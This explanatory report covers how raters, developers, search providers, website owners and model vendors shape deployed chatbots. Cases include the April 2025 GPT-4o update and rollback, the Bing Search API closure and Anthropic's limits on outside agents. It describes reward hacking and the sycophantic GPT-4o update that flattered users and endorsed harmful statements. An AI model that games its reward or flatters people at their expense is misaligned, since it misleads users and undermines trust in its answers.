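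Developers can then train the model on people's preferences. The classic method has three steps:

1. People compare two answers to the same question and pick the better one. The developer collects thousands of these comparisons.
2. Engineers train a second model, the reward model, to give higher scores to the answers people preferred.
3. The chatbot answers new questions, the reward model scores each answer, and training adjusts the chatbot's weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

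In the second step, engineers usually use a formula that turns the gap between two scores into a prediction:

chance that a person prefers A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

If two answers have equal scores, the predicted chance that a person will prefer the first is 50%. A one-point lead raises that chance to 73%, and a three-point lead raises it to 95%. Engineers adjust the reward model until its predictions match the collected comparisons as closely as possible. The model can then use this limited amount of human work to score millions of answers that nobody has read.

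The reward model only approximates what people want, so training may lead the chatbot to give answers that score well but aren't good. Researchers call this reward hacking. To limit it, engineers often lower the score when the chatbot's answers move too far from those it would have given before this training.

OpenAI combines several rewards, which reflect whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's published rules for its models, and whether users like it. The balance between these rewards affects the result as much as the rewards themselves do, and OpenAI got that balance wrong in April 2025.

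### The update that flattered people

OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o over April 24 and 25, when about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The model became sycophantic, meaning that its responses were geared to pleasing users even when this was bad for them. It validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes the model as endorsing harmful statements.

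The update combined several changes that had each looked like an improvement, including fresher data and better use of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations. It also added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its main reward, which had been limiting flattery, and that the ratings probably made the problem worse because users sometimes favour answers that agree with them. In its first post-mortem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the mistake on focusing too much on short-term feedback.

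OpenAI did not publish the numbers, but a made-up example shows how giving a useful signal more weight can change which answer training favors. Suppose a user proposes a bad business plan. A candid answer gets 7 from the main reward and 4 from a reward that predicts thumbs-up, while a flattering answer gets 5 and 8. If the main reward counts for 90% of the total, the candid answer wins by 6.7 to 5.3. If it counts for only 60%, the flattering answer wins by 6.2 to 5.8, so training favors flattery even though the individual scores haven't changed. In this example, the flattering answer wins whenever the thumbs-up reward counts for more than a third of the total.

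OpenAI had tested the update before release. The automated test results looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. None of the tests measured sycophancy. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company trusted the users' reactions and released it anyway. It later called this "the wrong call" and promised to block future releases over problems of this kind, even when the metrics look good.

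Human judgement therefore both contributed to the problem and gave the best warning of it. Users' one-click ratings of single answers rewarded flattery, while people who had spent a long time with the model noticed that something was wrong. More single-answer ratings would not have fixed the update and might have made it worse.

### A quick fix and a deeper one

By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI knew the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, engineers changed ChatGPT's system prompt, its standing instructions. On Monday they began a full rollback to the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable.

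Editing the system prompt is the fastest way to change a chatbot's behaviour because it needs no training. The model receives the new instructions with the next request, and engineers can undo a bad edit just as quickly. But a prompt telling the model not to flatter people doesn't change its weights, so the tendency it learned in training remains, and the model may follow the instruction in one conversation and not in another. OpenAI credited its prompt change only with reducing much of the harm, and went ahead with the rollback. Small edits can also have side effects. A year later, Anthropic found that a line asking for shorter messages had made its coding agent worse.

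The rollback went further than editing the prompt because it replaced the model's weights. It was much quicker than training a corrected model, since the previous version was already finished and tested. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in just under a year, or about one every ten weeks. If OpenAI had not kept the older version, users might have had to rely on the edited prompt until engineers had trained and checked a replacement.

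ChatGPT users couldn't choose which version of GPT-4o they got. Everyone who selected it received the new version, then the new prompt, then the old version again. OpenAI hadn't announced the update beforehand because it expected the changes to be subtle. Programmers who used GPT-4o through the API could avoid the faulty update by requesting a dated version, such as the one from November 20, 2024, which was finished months earlier. But requesting a dated version didn't guarantee that the model would stay available, and those programmers later lost access to it altogether.

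### Removal, return and retirement

OpenAI first removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it released GPT-5. Users protested, and the company restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). Some users had grown attached to the model's warm and agreeable style. Others told the company they needed more time to move creative work to a newer model.

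On January 29, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day and that it had made GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 friendlier in response to the earlier complaints. The percentage understates GPT-4o's popularity because OpenAI had brought it back only for paying subscribers, so most users could not have chosen it. Even 0.1% of the 500 million people who used ChatGPT weekly the previous spring would be half a million.

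The retirement happened in stages:

| Where people used GPT-4o | Last day or planned shutdown |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT, for individual users | February 13, 2026 |
| API version that followed ChatGPT's | February 16, 2026 |
| Custom chatbots built by business and university customers | April 3, 2026 |
| Earliest dated API version, from May 2024 | October 23, 2026 |
| Last two dated API versions | January 14, 2027 |

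The effect of retiring GPT-4o depended on how people used it. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* explains that old conversations and custom chatbots moved automatically to newer models, so users could continue the same chats but got answers in a different style. A program that requests GPT-4o by name through the API is not switched automatically. After the shutdown date, it gets no answers until somebody changes the model name and checks that the replacement works.

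Programmers usually get much longer to prepare than ChatGPT's users did. VentureBeat reported that the API version closest to ChatGPT's would end after about three months' notice. OpenAI now promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, unless safety or legal concerns require a faster shutdown. But it gave only three months' notice that the last two dated GPT-4o versions would end on October 14, 2026. OpenAI also says some customers may be able to pay for dedicated machines to keep using a model after its shutdown date. It may therefore keep a model's weights after retiring it, and it decides whether anyone can use them.

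A small group of users is still campaigning to save GPT-4o. On October 7, 2026, a supporter known as BlueBeba proposed that OpenAI publish the model's weights as an archive, according to *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位. BlueBeba did not ask for the training data or methods, and compared the request to wanting a finished dish without its recipe. If OpenAI published the weights, it would no longer have to run the model for anyone.

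The August 2025 protest worked because many subscribers took part and OpenAI could easily restore GPT-4o. Protests had less force by 2026, when most people had stopped using the model. Subscribers can threaten to cancel, which would cost OpenAI money, but they can't keep a hosted model running once the company decides to shut it down.

### When labellers lose their work

Developers have cut off large suppliers of human ratings without visible interruption to their chatbots. Scale AI, one of the biggest suppliers, used a large force of contractors to label text and images, and later hired people with nursing qualifications or doctorates for harder tasks. In June 2025 Meta agreed to invest $14.3 billion for 49% of the company and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang. Scale's other customers then faced the risk that a rival would learn what they were working on.

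Fortune (2025) reported that Google, Scale's largest customer, planned to leave and that Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI were looking to pull back. OpenAI's finance chief first said that the company would keep working with Scale. Within days, a spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI was leaving, according to *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup’s Meta deal* (Metz, 2025). The spokesperson added that Scale met only a small fraction of OpenAI's data needs and that OpenAI had already been reducing its work with the company because it wanted more specialised expertise. Much of that work was going to newer suppliers such as Mercor, which finds experts to help train models.

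Scale suffered much more than its customers. *Meta-Backed Scale AI Cuts Dozens of Frontier Data Jobs in Fresh Restructuring* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Scale cut roughly 14% of its staff about a month after the deal, and in December 2026 cut dozens more from the team that serves the leading AI labs. The article lists OpenAI and Google among those labs, so their break with Scale may not have been complete or permanent. Scale is also moving into AI applications, and its sales of these are on track to overtake its data business within 18 months, according to *Scale AI names ex-Google Cloud COO Francis deSouza as CEO* (Dina, 2026).

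xAI made a similar change with its own staff. On the night of September 12, 2025, the company laid off at least 500 of the people who labelled data for its Grok chatbot. Reuters' *Musk's xAI lays off hundreds of data annotators* (2025) describes them as generalists and adds that xAI planned to employ ten times as many specialists. The team had been the company's largest, and the cuts reduced it from about 1,500 people to 1,000, according to Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk’s Startup xAI Is Laying Off 500 Employees*.

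The layoffs could not have changed the version of Grok that people were using that night, because its weights already contained whatever the annotators had taught it. The effect on later versions is much harder to judge. There seems to be no published comparison that isolates it, and comparing Grok before and after September would not isolate it either, because xAI was hiring specialists and changing its training at the same time. The effect of OpenAI's departure from Scale is similarly uncertain. OpenAI has since released several generations of models, so the departure did not stop its progress, but outsiders cannot tell whether it caused a delay.

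Losing human raters could harm a chatbot almost immediately in one way, because developers also use human judgements to notice faults in models already in use. OpenAI spent the weekend after its April update watching users' feedback and other signs of trouble, then acted on what it saw. If nobody had been looking, the flattering version might have stayed for weeks. A developer that dismissed everyone who checks its chatbot's answers would keep the same model but take longer to find its faults.

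The workers have little leverage. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report on American data workers by the union Communications Workers of America, lists complaints including low wages, unpaid training time and sudden loss of access to work. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, follows a former content marketer who uses the name Katya. She joined a Mercor project in which hundreds of people wrote sample questions, ideal answers and standards for judging responses. The project paused two days later, and a manager soon announced that it was over.

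Katya never learned whose model she was training, because managers called the company only "the client". Workers in that position would struggle to organise a strike against a particular chatbot. If they did strike, the chatbot would keep running, and the developer could use the months before its next release to find other workers or change its methods. Specialists are harder to replace than generalists, so a boycott by, say, most of the doctors who train medical models could make the next version worse, but it wouldn't stop the current one.

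### Ratings from machines

Developers have two main substitutes for human ratings. They can have an AI model compare answers using written principles, or they can use a program that runs code to see whether it works, or checks a maths answer against the known solution, and gives a reward based on the result.

A method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO) shows how little human input this can require. The model tries the same problem several times, and a program gives each attempt a reward. The training software then compares each reward with the average for the group:

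advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose a model tries a maths problem eight times and gets it right twice. Each right answer scores 1 and each wrong one scores 0, so the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The right answers get an advantage of about +1.73 and the wrong ones about −0.58. Training makes the steps that led to right answers more likely and the others less likely. If all eight attempts are right, or all are wrong, the scores are identical and the model learns nothing from that problem. People therefore still have to choose problems of suitable difficulty, and they also have to make sure the checking program is correct.

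Nvidia trained its 2026 model Nemotron 3.5 Lightning with GRPO on tasks in mathematics, code and science, but also on using tools, following instructions and holding conversations, so the approach has spread beyond school-style exercises. In many jobs, though, the work has no answer that a program can check. No program can decide for certain whether an advertisement is persuasive or a financial analysis is sound, and 凤凰网 reports that AI companies have paid professionals billions of dollars to write detailed standards for such work.

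These standards let an expert's judgement cover more of a model's attempts than a rating does. Suppose a lawyer spends four hours writing a list of criteria for one contract. If the model attempts the task 1,000 times during training and an AI judge marks every attempt, that is about 14 seconds of the lawyer's time per attempt. If the criteria leave something out, the AI judge can repeat that mistake in all 1,000 marks.

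The market for this work suggests that developers still need people, although machine checks have changed what they want from them. Mercor says about 30,000 professionals work through its platform each week, 凤凰网 reports. In November 2026, *AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs* (Malone, 2026) described platforms recruiting specialists at $100 an hour or more. Mercor also plans to open an office in Asia in 2027, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*. Meanwhile, xAI and Scale have been cutting jobs. None of these figures measures how much human judgement goes into a given model, since spending can rise just because developers are training more models on more kinds of work.

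The flattering version of GPT-4o is a reason to be cautious about leaving all the checks to machines. It passed its automated tests because nobody had written one for flattery, and the people who vaguely sensed a problem could not have written a precise rule for it beforehand. Newer AI judges may catch more of these problems, but people still have to decide what the judges should look for.

### Stopping the training or changing the model

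A finished model keeps working if human rating or fine-tuning stops, but it gradually becomes outdated. A developer that replaces or withdraws a hosted version changes what all its users get, usually within a day. People therefore influence future models slowly through labelling and retraining, while the developer has immediate power over the current model because it controls the servers.

| Action | Effect on the model in use | When users notice |
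|---|---|---|
| Raters stop work | None, though faults may take longer to find | When the next version is late or worse |
| Developer stops fine-tuning | None | As the model falls behind |
| Developer edits the system prompt | Same weights, different instructions | With the next request |
| Developer rolls back to an older version | Different weights | Within about a day for GPT-4o |
| Developer retires the version | Nobody can reach it, except by special arrangement | On the shutdown date |

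OpenAI's fine-tuning service shows the difference between stopping training and withdrawing a model. Businesses use the service to train their own versions of OpenAI's models, for example to answer customers in a particular style. OpenAI is closing it in stages. In May 2026 the company closed it to organisations that had never used it, and in July to those that had not run a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. From January 6, 2027, the remaining customers will be unable to start new training.

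From January 6, a shop whose customer-service bot runs on a fine-tuned version of GPT-4o will no longer be able to retrain it to handle a new product, though the bot will keep answering as usual. OpenAI plans to shut down the last GPT-4o versions in the API on January 14. It states that fine-tuned models end with the models they are based on, so the bot will then stop answering. Even if the shop supplied all the examples and paid for the training, it can't keep the bot running elsewhere, because the fine-tuned model runs only on OpenAI's machines.

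Timing can blur the distinction. A developer loses very little by skipping one round of fine-tuning, but may lose most of its users to better models if it stops for two years. A chatbot may also need retraining quickly if people find a dangerous fault that a system prompt can't control and no safe earlier version exists. Engineers who refused to retrain it would then have real leverage, because the developer would have to choose between offering a faulty model and offering none.

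### When someone else holds the weights

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up sole control over retraining it. In early 2025 the AI search company Perplexity further trained DeepSeek-R1, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, to discuss subjects censored in China. It released the result as R1 1776, as reported in The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1*. Perplexity did not need DeepSeek to run the model, supply new ratings or agree to the change in the model's answers.

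Perplexity had to provide its own human checks. *R1 1776*, the page that accompanies the model's weights, describes a test with more than 1,000 examples in several languages. Human annotators and AI judges assessed how often the model dodged a question or gave a sanitised answer. The company also found that R1 1776 performed about as well as the original model on mathematics and reasoning. Perplexity chose and ran these tests itself, so they are good evidence that it retrained the model successfully for its own purposes, but weaker evidence for its claim that the answers are unbiased.

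The new version's weights are also open, and according to Artificial Analysis' *R1 1776* they are available for self-hosting under the permissive MIT licence. Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, counted 57,030 downloads in one month and 11 versions that other people had fine-tuned from it. Most individuals could not run the full model at home, because its 671 billion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights, take two bytes each, or about 1.34 terabytes in total. Holding them in memory would take at least 17 chips with 80 gigabytes each. The weights of a version compressed to half a byte per parameter would fit on five.

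OpenAI can decide which version of GPT-4o everyone uses, but neither DeepSeek nor Perplexity has that control over R1. People who preferred the original R1 could keep running it after Perplexity released its own version. GPT-4o's supporters could do the same if OpenAI published the model's weights and they could pay for the machines. To improve the model, they would also need people to test and retrain it, and if one of their updates went wrong, each host would have to decide whether to replace the faulty version.

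## The closing of the Bing Search API and access to current information

A chatbot can answer questions about this morning's news without being retrained, because retrieval can supply the articles when somebody asks. But retrieval relies on people and companies that often have no contract with the developer, including reporters, website owners and the companies that index the web. In August 2025, Microsoft closed its Bing index to many of the products that had used it.

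### What Microsoft withdrew

On May 12, 2025, Microsoft announced that it would close the Bing Search APIs on August 11. Developers used them to send queries from their own software and get back lists of web pages, images or news. The closure applied to both free and paying customers, according to PPC Land (2025), and nobody could set up a new connection after the announcement. Microsoft warned that it would shut down all existing connections.

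The biggest customers apparently got better terms. heise's *Now AI agents are coming* cites a Wired report that companies such as the search engine DuckDuckGo would keep long-term access, while small developers would lose it.

Microsoft recommended a replacement, Grounding with Bing Search, which lets AI agents on its cloud search the web. The old APIs gave developers the raw results to filter and arrange, but the new service passes results straight to the model, and the developer sees only the finished answer with its links. To switch, a developer whose chatbot ran elsewhere would have to rebuild part of it on Microsoft's cloud.

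The replacement also cost more. PPC Land put it at $35 per 1,000 searches, compared with $6 to $25 for the old service. At those prices, 100,000 searches a month would have cost $600 to $2,500 before the change and $3,500 after it. Microsoft's current price page, *Grounding with Bing*, lists $14 per 1,000, which would reduce the monthly cost to $1,400.

Glean, which sells an AI assistant for searching a firm's documents, didn't take up Microsoft's offer. Glean (2025) announced in its release notes that it would automatically move all its Bing customers to search services from Brave and OpenAI between July 16 and August 8, three days before the shutdown. Brave, which also makes a web browser, has its own index. The AI companies Cohere, Perplexity and Mistral were already using it, at $5 or $9 per 1,000 queries, according to heise.

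Microsoft had been tightening its terms for years. In early 2023 one common plan cost $7 per 1,000 searches, according to ITPro's *Microsoft hikes Bing Search API prices to “reflect technology investments”*, and by 2025 the same plan cost $25. Thurrott's *Microsoft to Cut Off Bing Results to AI Rivals* cites a Bloomberg report that Microsoft had threatened to cut off partners who used Bing results in competing chatbots.

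Google is now closing its own equivalent, which no longer takes new customers and will end on January 1, 2027, according to Google's *Custom Search JSON API*. Until then, existing customers pay $5 per 1,000 queries and can make up to 10,000 a day. Google's suggested replacement covers up to 50 websites. Anyone who needs the whole web has to fill in a form and wait for an individual price, according to heise's *Google is discontinuing its free web search index for developers*.

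Developers can also buy results from companies that scrape search engines by running automated searches and copying the results pages. A court order or a new technical barrier could cut off this supply too. In December 2025 Google sued one of these companies, SerpApi, alleging that it had bypassed technical barriers to copy results on a huge scale.

### From a web page to an answer

Retrieval starts long before anyone asks a question:

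1. Somebody writes a page and publishes it.
2. A crawler, a program that visits web pages automatically, copies the page if the site's owner lets it in.
3. The search company adds the page to its index, which records the pages on which each word appears.
4. A user asks a question. The model decides whether it needs to search and, if so, writes a query.
5. The search engine ranks the matching pages and returns passages from the best ones.
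6. Software adds those passages to the prompt, and the model writes an answer from them.

Microsoft's *Grounding with Bing Search* gives the example of a user in Seattle who asks whether to take an umbrella. The model can't have learned today's weather in training, so it searches for a forecast. Bing returns five results by default and 50 at most, and the model can search again if the results don't help.

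Ranking affects the answer because the model only sees the passages near the top. One simple method gives more weight to rare words:

weight of a word = log₁₀(pages in the index ÷ pages containing the word)

In an index of one million pages, a word that appears on all of them has a weight of 0. If "mayor" appears on 10,000 pages, its weight is 2, and if the name of a small town appears on 100, its weight is 4. For a question about that town's mayor, a page with both words scores 6 and ranks above a page about mayors in general. Modern search engines also rank pages by their meaning, their age and how many other sites link to them.

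A search company also needs permission to copy pages, and its customers need permission to use the results. Microsoft's *Legal Terms for Bing Search APIs, with your LLM* allowed customers to give results to a language model, but let Microsoft revoke the licence and barred customers from storing or copying the results. A chatbot's operator therefore could not lawfully stockpile Bing results before the shutdown.

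### One question, with and without search

Every model has a training cut-off, the date its training data ends. Suppose that in December 2026 a developer asks a model with a June 2025 cut-off what Grounding with Bing Search costs. Without retrieval, the model will probably answer $35 per 1,000 searches, because the articles it learned from gave that price, which was correct when training ended.

With retrieval, the model searches for the service's name and the word "price". If Microsoft's price page is among the results, the software adds the passage listing $14 to the prompt, and the model gives the right answer with a link.

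Search can also return an outdated page. Articles from May 2025 still give the $35 price, and if one of them ranks above Microsoft's page, the model may repeat the old figure and cite the article. Microsoft lets developers restrict results to pages that Bing discovered in the past day, week or month, or between chosen dates. A one-month limit might remove the old articles, but it could also remove the price page if Bing had discovered it earlier. Up-to-date answers therefore depend on good ranking as well as access to an index.

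### How much worse a model does without search

OpenAI measured the effect of search on SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions. GPT-4o answered about 38% correctly from memory, while a version built to search the web answered 90% correctly, according to the company's *New tools for building agents* (2025). The answers shouldn't change over time, so the gap mostly reflects obscure facts that the model had never learned properly. A newer model that remembers more would lose less on this test without search, but no model can remember events from after its training data ended.

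Search helps much less if the model isn't good at using it. In *BrowseComp* (2025), Wei, Sun and colleagues at OpenAI wrote 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check. GPT-4o scored 0.6% on its own and 1.9% with web browsing. Deep Research, an OpenAI agent trained to keep searching and to change its approach, scored 51.5%. The writers made the questions unusually hard on purpose and checked that GPT-4o couldn't answer them, so everyday questions need much less persistence.

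Dai, Teehan and Ren tested the effect of time more directly in *Are LLMs Prescient?* (2025), using questions generated from daily news. They asked models to predict how each event would turn out, and accuracy was lower for events further past the end of the models' training data. Giving the models earlier news articles helped, but accuracy still declined over time. Because the questions called for predictions, accuracy depended on forecasting skill as well as knowledge of facts. Still, the decline even with articles suggests that an old model also gets worse at interpreting new information, perhaps because it lacks the background needed to understand the articles.

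Search can fail without warning, as it did when Bing went down at about 3 a.m. Eastern time on May 23, 2024. SiliconANGLE's *Global outages hit Microsoft Bing, DuckDuckGo, ChatGPT Search and Copilot* (2024) reports that DuckDuckGo and ChatGPT's internet search returned errors, while Microsoft's Copilot would not load at all. Microsoft announced a partial recovery at noon. Windows Central's *Copilot, Bing, and other Microsoft services are down* (2024) reports that ChatGPT lost its ability to search the web. The outage may also have affected Copilot through other shared systems, so it isn't clear that losing search alone stopped it. But that loss would be enough to stop any system whose operator had programmed it to refuse to answer without search results.

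The damage to a particular product depends on how many of its questions concern recent events. In a made-up example, a chatbot answers 90% of questions about older matters correctly, with or without search. Search also gives it 90% on recent events, but without search it gets only 10% of those right:

overall accuracy without search = (share of older questions × 90%) + (share of recent questions × 10%)

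If a fifth of a homework helper's questions are about recent events, losing search access would cut its accuracy from 90% to 74%. A news chatbot for which nine in ten questions are about recent events would fall to 18% and be useless, even though its model still worked.

Some tasks hardly change over time. The product of 17 and 24 is always 408, and a model without search can still translate a letter or write a sorting program in a stable programming language. Programming without search becomes harder when the tools change. For instance, a model trained before Anthropic changed its computer-use tool may write requests that Claude Opus 5.5 now rejects. It would need the new documentation but wouldn't need to relearn programming.

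### Website owners and crawlers

Search companies can only index pages that their crawlers can copy, and website owners have begun to restrict crawling. Many of them use Cloudflare, which also delivers ChatGPT's traffic. On July 1, 2025, Cloudflare announced that it would block AI crawlers by default unless they had permission. In practice, it began asking the owner of every new site whether to allow them. Cloudflare (2025) reported that its share of the web was 20% and that more than a million customers had already used an earlier option to block AI crawlers.

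A year later, Cloudflare separated the crawlers by purpose. In *Your site, your rules* (2026), it announced defaults for new sites, starting on September 15, 2026.

| Purpose of the crawler | Announced default for new sites | Effect of a block on a chatbot already in use |
|---|---|---|
| Search: builds an index | Allowed | Search results gradually lose the site's new pages |
| Agent: opens a page for a user who has just asked | Blocked on pages with ads | The chatbot can't open that page |
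| Training: collects text to train a model | Blocked on pages with ads | None; later models may know less |

A site owner who blocks training therefore doesn't affect chatbots already in use, but blocking agents can make their answers worse. Neither kind of blocking stops someone else from reporting the same facts on a site that allows crawlers.

Google, Apple and Microsoft complicate these choices because each uses one crawler for both search and training. In July, Cloudflare planned to block all three crawlers on sites that refused AI training, which could have removed those sites from search results. It dropped the plan in the following weeks. *Cloudflare drops planned Googlebot block for sites refusing AI training* (Rijo, 2026) describes a new setting that lets the three crawlers in with an instruction not to use the pages for training. The instruction goes in robots.txt, a text file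 in which a site's owner sets rules for crawlers.

The new setting blocks crawlers that only collect training data, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Meta. It can't stop Google, Apple or Microsoft from training on a page once their crawlers have copied it, so the owner has to trust them not to. Google and Apple already honour requests not to train, according to *Cloudflare Lets Sites Disallow AI Training Without Blocking Googlebot* (Southern, 2026). Microsoft plans to do so from early 2027. Owners can still choose a stricter setting that blocks all three companies' crawlers, but they then lose their place in search results.

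Few website owners want to block search engines, because they need the visitors that search engines send. Rijo reports that 17% of sites on Cloudflare block AI training but fewer than 1% block search. Companies with a popular search engine therefore have an advantage over AI developers without one.

Cloudflare has also tried to give website owners a reason to let crawlers in. *Cloudflare gives AI crawlers a September deadline to pay up* (Constantin, 2026) describes a plan to pay publishers when their content shapes an AI answer. If such payments become common, access to current information will depend more on money than on technical blocks, and small developers may find it harder to afford.

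### When withholding information works

Microsoft had less leverage over AI products in 2025 than its size would suggest. It gave three months' notice before closing the Bing Search API, and Glean expected to finish moving its customers in a little over three weeks. The other indexes may not have been as good as Bing's, but they were good enough for Glean to keep offering web search. Microsoft had even less leverage over large AI companies, since several already used Brave.

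More suppliers have since entered the market. On August 4, 2026, Amazon added web search to its cloud service for several OpenAI models, and customers can turn it on with one setting in their requests (AWS's *Amazon Bedrock launches Web Search for OpenAI GPT models* (2026)). Competition may also help explain why Microsoft cut its price from $35 to $14, though Microsoft has not said so.

A sudden cut-off would be more disruptive than a planned closure, because operators would have no time to rewrite software or sign a new contract. An operator with a second search supplier already connected could switch within minutes, unless both suppliers use the same index. DuckDuckGo, for example, also failed during the Bing outage, so a chatbot could not have used it as a backup.

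The owner of a unique source has more power. In 2024 the discussion site Reddit blocked search engines that had no agreement with it. 404 Media found that Bing, DuckDuckGo and others no longer showed Reddit posts from the previous week, which left Google as the only major search engine with new Reddit results. Kagi, a small paid search engine, could still find them because it bought part of its index from Google. If somebody wants to know how Reddit users are reacting to a new product, a chatbot can't replace their posts with a newspaper article.

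Ordinary news is much harder to withhold. If three news sites report the same event and each independently has a 17% chance of blocking a chatbot, the chance that all three block it is 0.17³, or about 0.5%. Publishers' decisions aren't really independent, since dozens of them publicly backed Cloudflare's policy together in 2025, but facts still spread quickly from one site to another. Publishers have more control over original investigations and detailed data, at least until someone else summarises them.

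None of these companies could stop a dangerous AI system by refusing to let it search. An agent that had already learned to break into computers would keep that skill. Without search, it would struggle to find newly published software flaws or details about a target, which could make an attack slower or less likely to succeed. But it might get the information another way, such as by opening web pages directly. Search companies and website owners are therefore in a better position to bargain with AI developers over payment than to help officials in an emergency.

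### Keeping a self-hosted model up to date

People who run a model on their own machine can connect it to a commercial search service, but they then depend on that company's index and terms. They can avoid this dependence by storing the information themselves. A downloaded copy of Wikipedia fits on an ordinary laptop, and a local search program can find passages in it without an internet connection. The copy supplies many facts the model may not be able to produce on its own, but only up to the day of the download. If the owner replaces the copy every 30 days, it will be 15 days old on average, but if nobody replaces it, it will become outdated just as the model does.

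A private store of documents can stay current for longer, because the people who use it also write what goes into it. A law firm's assistant can find a contract signed this morning as soon as somebody saves the file. The tax-advice bot with no internet connection could also give the new thresholds if a member of staff loaded them before the tax year began. That person would also have to delete the old thresholds or mark them as out of date, because the bot might otherwise retrieve both. Fine-tuning the model on new documents is slower, and removing a fact from the weights is harder than deleting a file.

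Independent indexes could reduce the dependence on Microsoft and Google for questions about the wider web. heise describes a joint project by two European search engines, Ecosia and Qwant, and a publicly funded European project called Open Web Search, which is building an open index. A user who downloaded part of such an index could search it without sending queries to anyone, but somebody would have to keep crawling the web to refresh it. New crawlers also send website owners far fewer visitors than Google does. Cloudflare's defaults do not currently block search crawlers, but an owner can block a small one and lose little traffic.

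## Anthropic's limits on outside agent programs and the software around a model

An agent needs its model at every step, but search results only for some tasks. In 2025 and 2026 Anthropic restricted how several other companies' products could use Claude. The products kept working, and most of their users could either pay more to keep using Claude or switch to another model.

### Who lost access to Claude

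In early June 2025, Anthropic gave Windsurf, a program for writing code with AI models, less than a week's notice that it would lose nearly all its direct capacity for the Claude 3.x models. *Statement on Anthropic Model Availability* (2025), on the website of Windsurf's current owner, Cognition, explains that other hosts could supply some Claude capacity but not enough. Windsurf therefore removed the models for free and trial users and cut its rate for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro by a quarter. Those users could still use Claude with their own Anthropic API key, paying Anthropic directly.

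Anthropic cut Windsurf's access to Claude days after news leaked that OpenAI planned to buy Windsurf for $3 billion. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic confirmed that this was the main reason and added that computing capacity was scarce, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025). Windsurf replied that it had always been willing to pay. By July 16, its paying users had direct access to a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.

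The disputes of 2026 were about price. Anthropic sells Claude to individuals for a flat monthly fee and to programmers through the API, where they pay for each token (the word fragments used to measure text). OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, let people use their flat-rate plans by presenting itself to Anthropic's servers as Claude Code. Anthropic blocked this in January. It said such programs caused faults that it couldn't diagnose and that users blamed on the model, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic cracks down on unauthorized Claude usage by third party harnesses*. Anthropic also banned some accounts by mistake. It soon lifted all the bans it knew of, and OpenCode added support for ChatGPT subscriptions, according to PiunikaWeb's *Anthropic reportedly blocking non official Claude API connections* (2026).

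On April 4, Anthropic stopped subscribers from using their plans with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that has a lasting memory and takes instructions through apps such as WhatsApp. Anthropic told customers that such tools put "an outsized strain on our systems", in an email quoted in TechRadar's *Bad news Claude users* (2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic cuts Claude subscribers off from OpenClaw in cost crackdown* (2026) estimates that one OpenClaw agent running all day could use $1,000 to $5,000 worth of Claude at API prices, while the top subscription cost $200 a month. OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, who had joined OpenAI in February, and an investor said they tried to negotiate but got only a week's delay.

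Subscribers could keep OpenClaw running on Claude by buying extra usage or an API key. Anthropic gave them a one-time credit worth a month's subscription, but some reported that their costs rose 10- to 50-fold.

Then, in May, Anthropic announced that subscriptions would cover outside agents again, through a separate monthly credit. The credit would be $20 to $200, depending on the plan, according to Zed, which makes a code editor. When it ran out, requests would stop until the next month unless the customer had agreed to pay API prices. Anthropic paused the change on June 15, the day it was due to take effect. Outside apps still draw on ordinary subscription limits, according to Anthropic's *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* (2026). They could lose that access, because Anthropic's *Legal and compliance* still forbids outside developers to route their users' requests through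 subscriptions, and the company may enforce this rule "without prior notice".

There seems to be no published count of people who switched models. The Next Web cites an estimate of more than 135,000 running copies of OpenClaw in April, but some of those used other companies' models. Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026) describes angry users who claimed to be moving to OpenAI's Codex, and OpenAI offered new business customers two free months of Codex. Windsurf and OpenClaw already supported several models, so Anthropic could make them worse or more expensive but couldn't shut them down.

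### How a scaffold turns text into actions

A scaffold, which carries out what the model writes, works in a loop. Suppose the owner of a small shop asks an agent to find unpaid invoices and email a reminder to each customer:

1. The scaffold sends the model its standing instructions, a list of tools and the owner's request.
2. The model replies with a tool call, a short piece of text that names a tool and what to do with it, such as "list invoices more than 30 days late".
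3. The scaffold checks the call against its permission rules. It may run the call, refuse it or show the owner an approval prompt.
4. The scaffold runs the call, using the shop's credentials (a password or access key) for the accounting service.
5. It adds the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model.
6. The loop repeats until the model replies without a tool call or reaches a limit on steps, time or spending.

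Many scaffolds also save notes for later sessions, such as a note that one customer has agreed to pay in instalments. Removing one part of a scaffold at a time shows what each part contributes.

| Part removed | What remains of the invoice job |
|---|---|
| Access to the model | The scaffold can still open the accounts, but nothing chooses the next step |
| All tools | A chatbot that can draft a reminder if the owner pastes in the details |
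| Sending results back | A single tool call; the model never receives the list of late invoices |
| Memory between sessions | Today's job works, but next month the agent may chase the customer who is paying in instalments |
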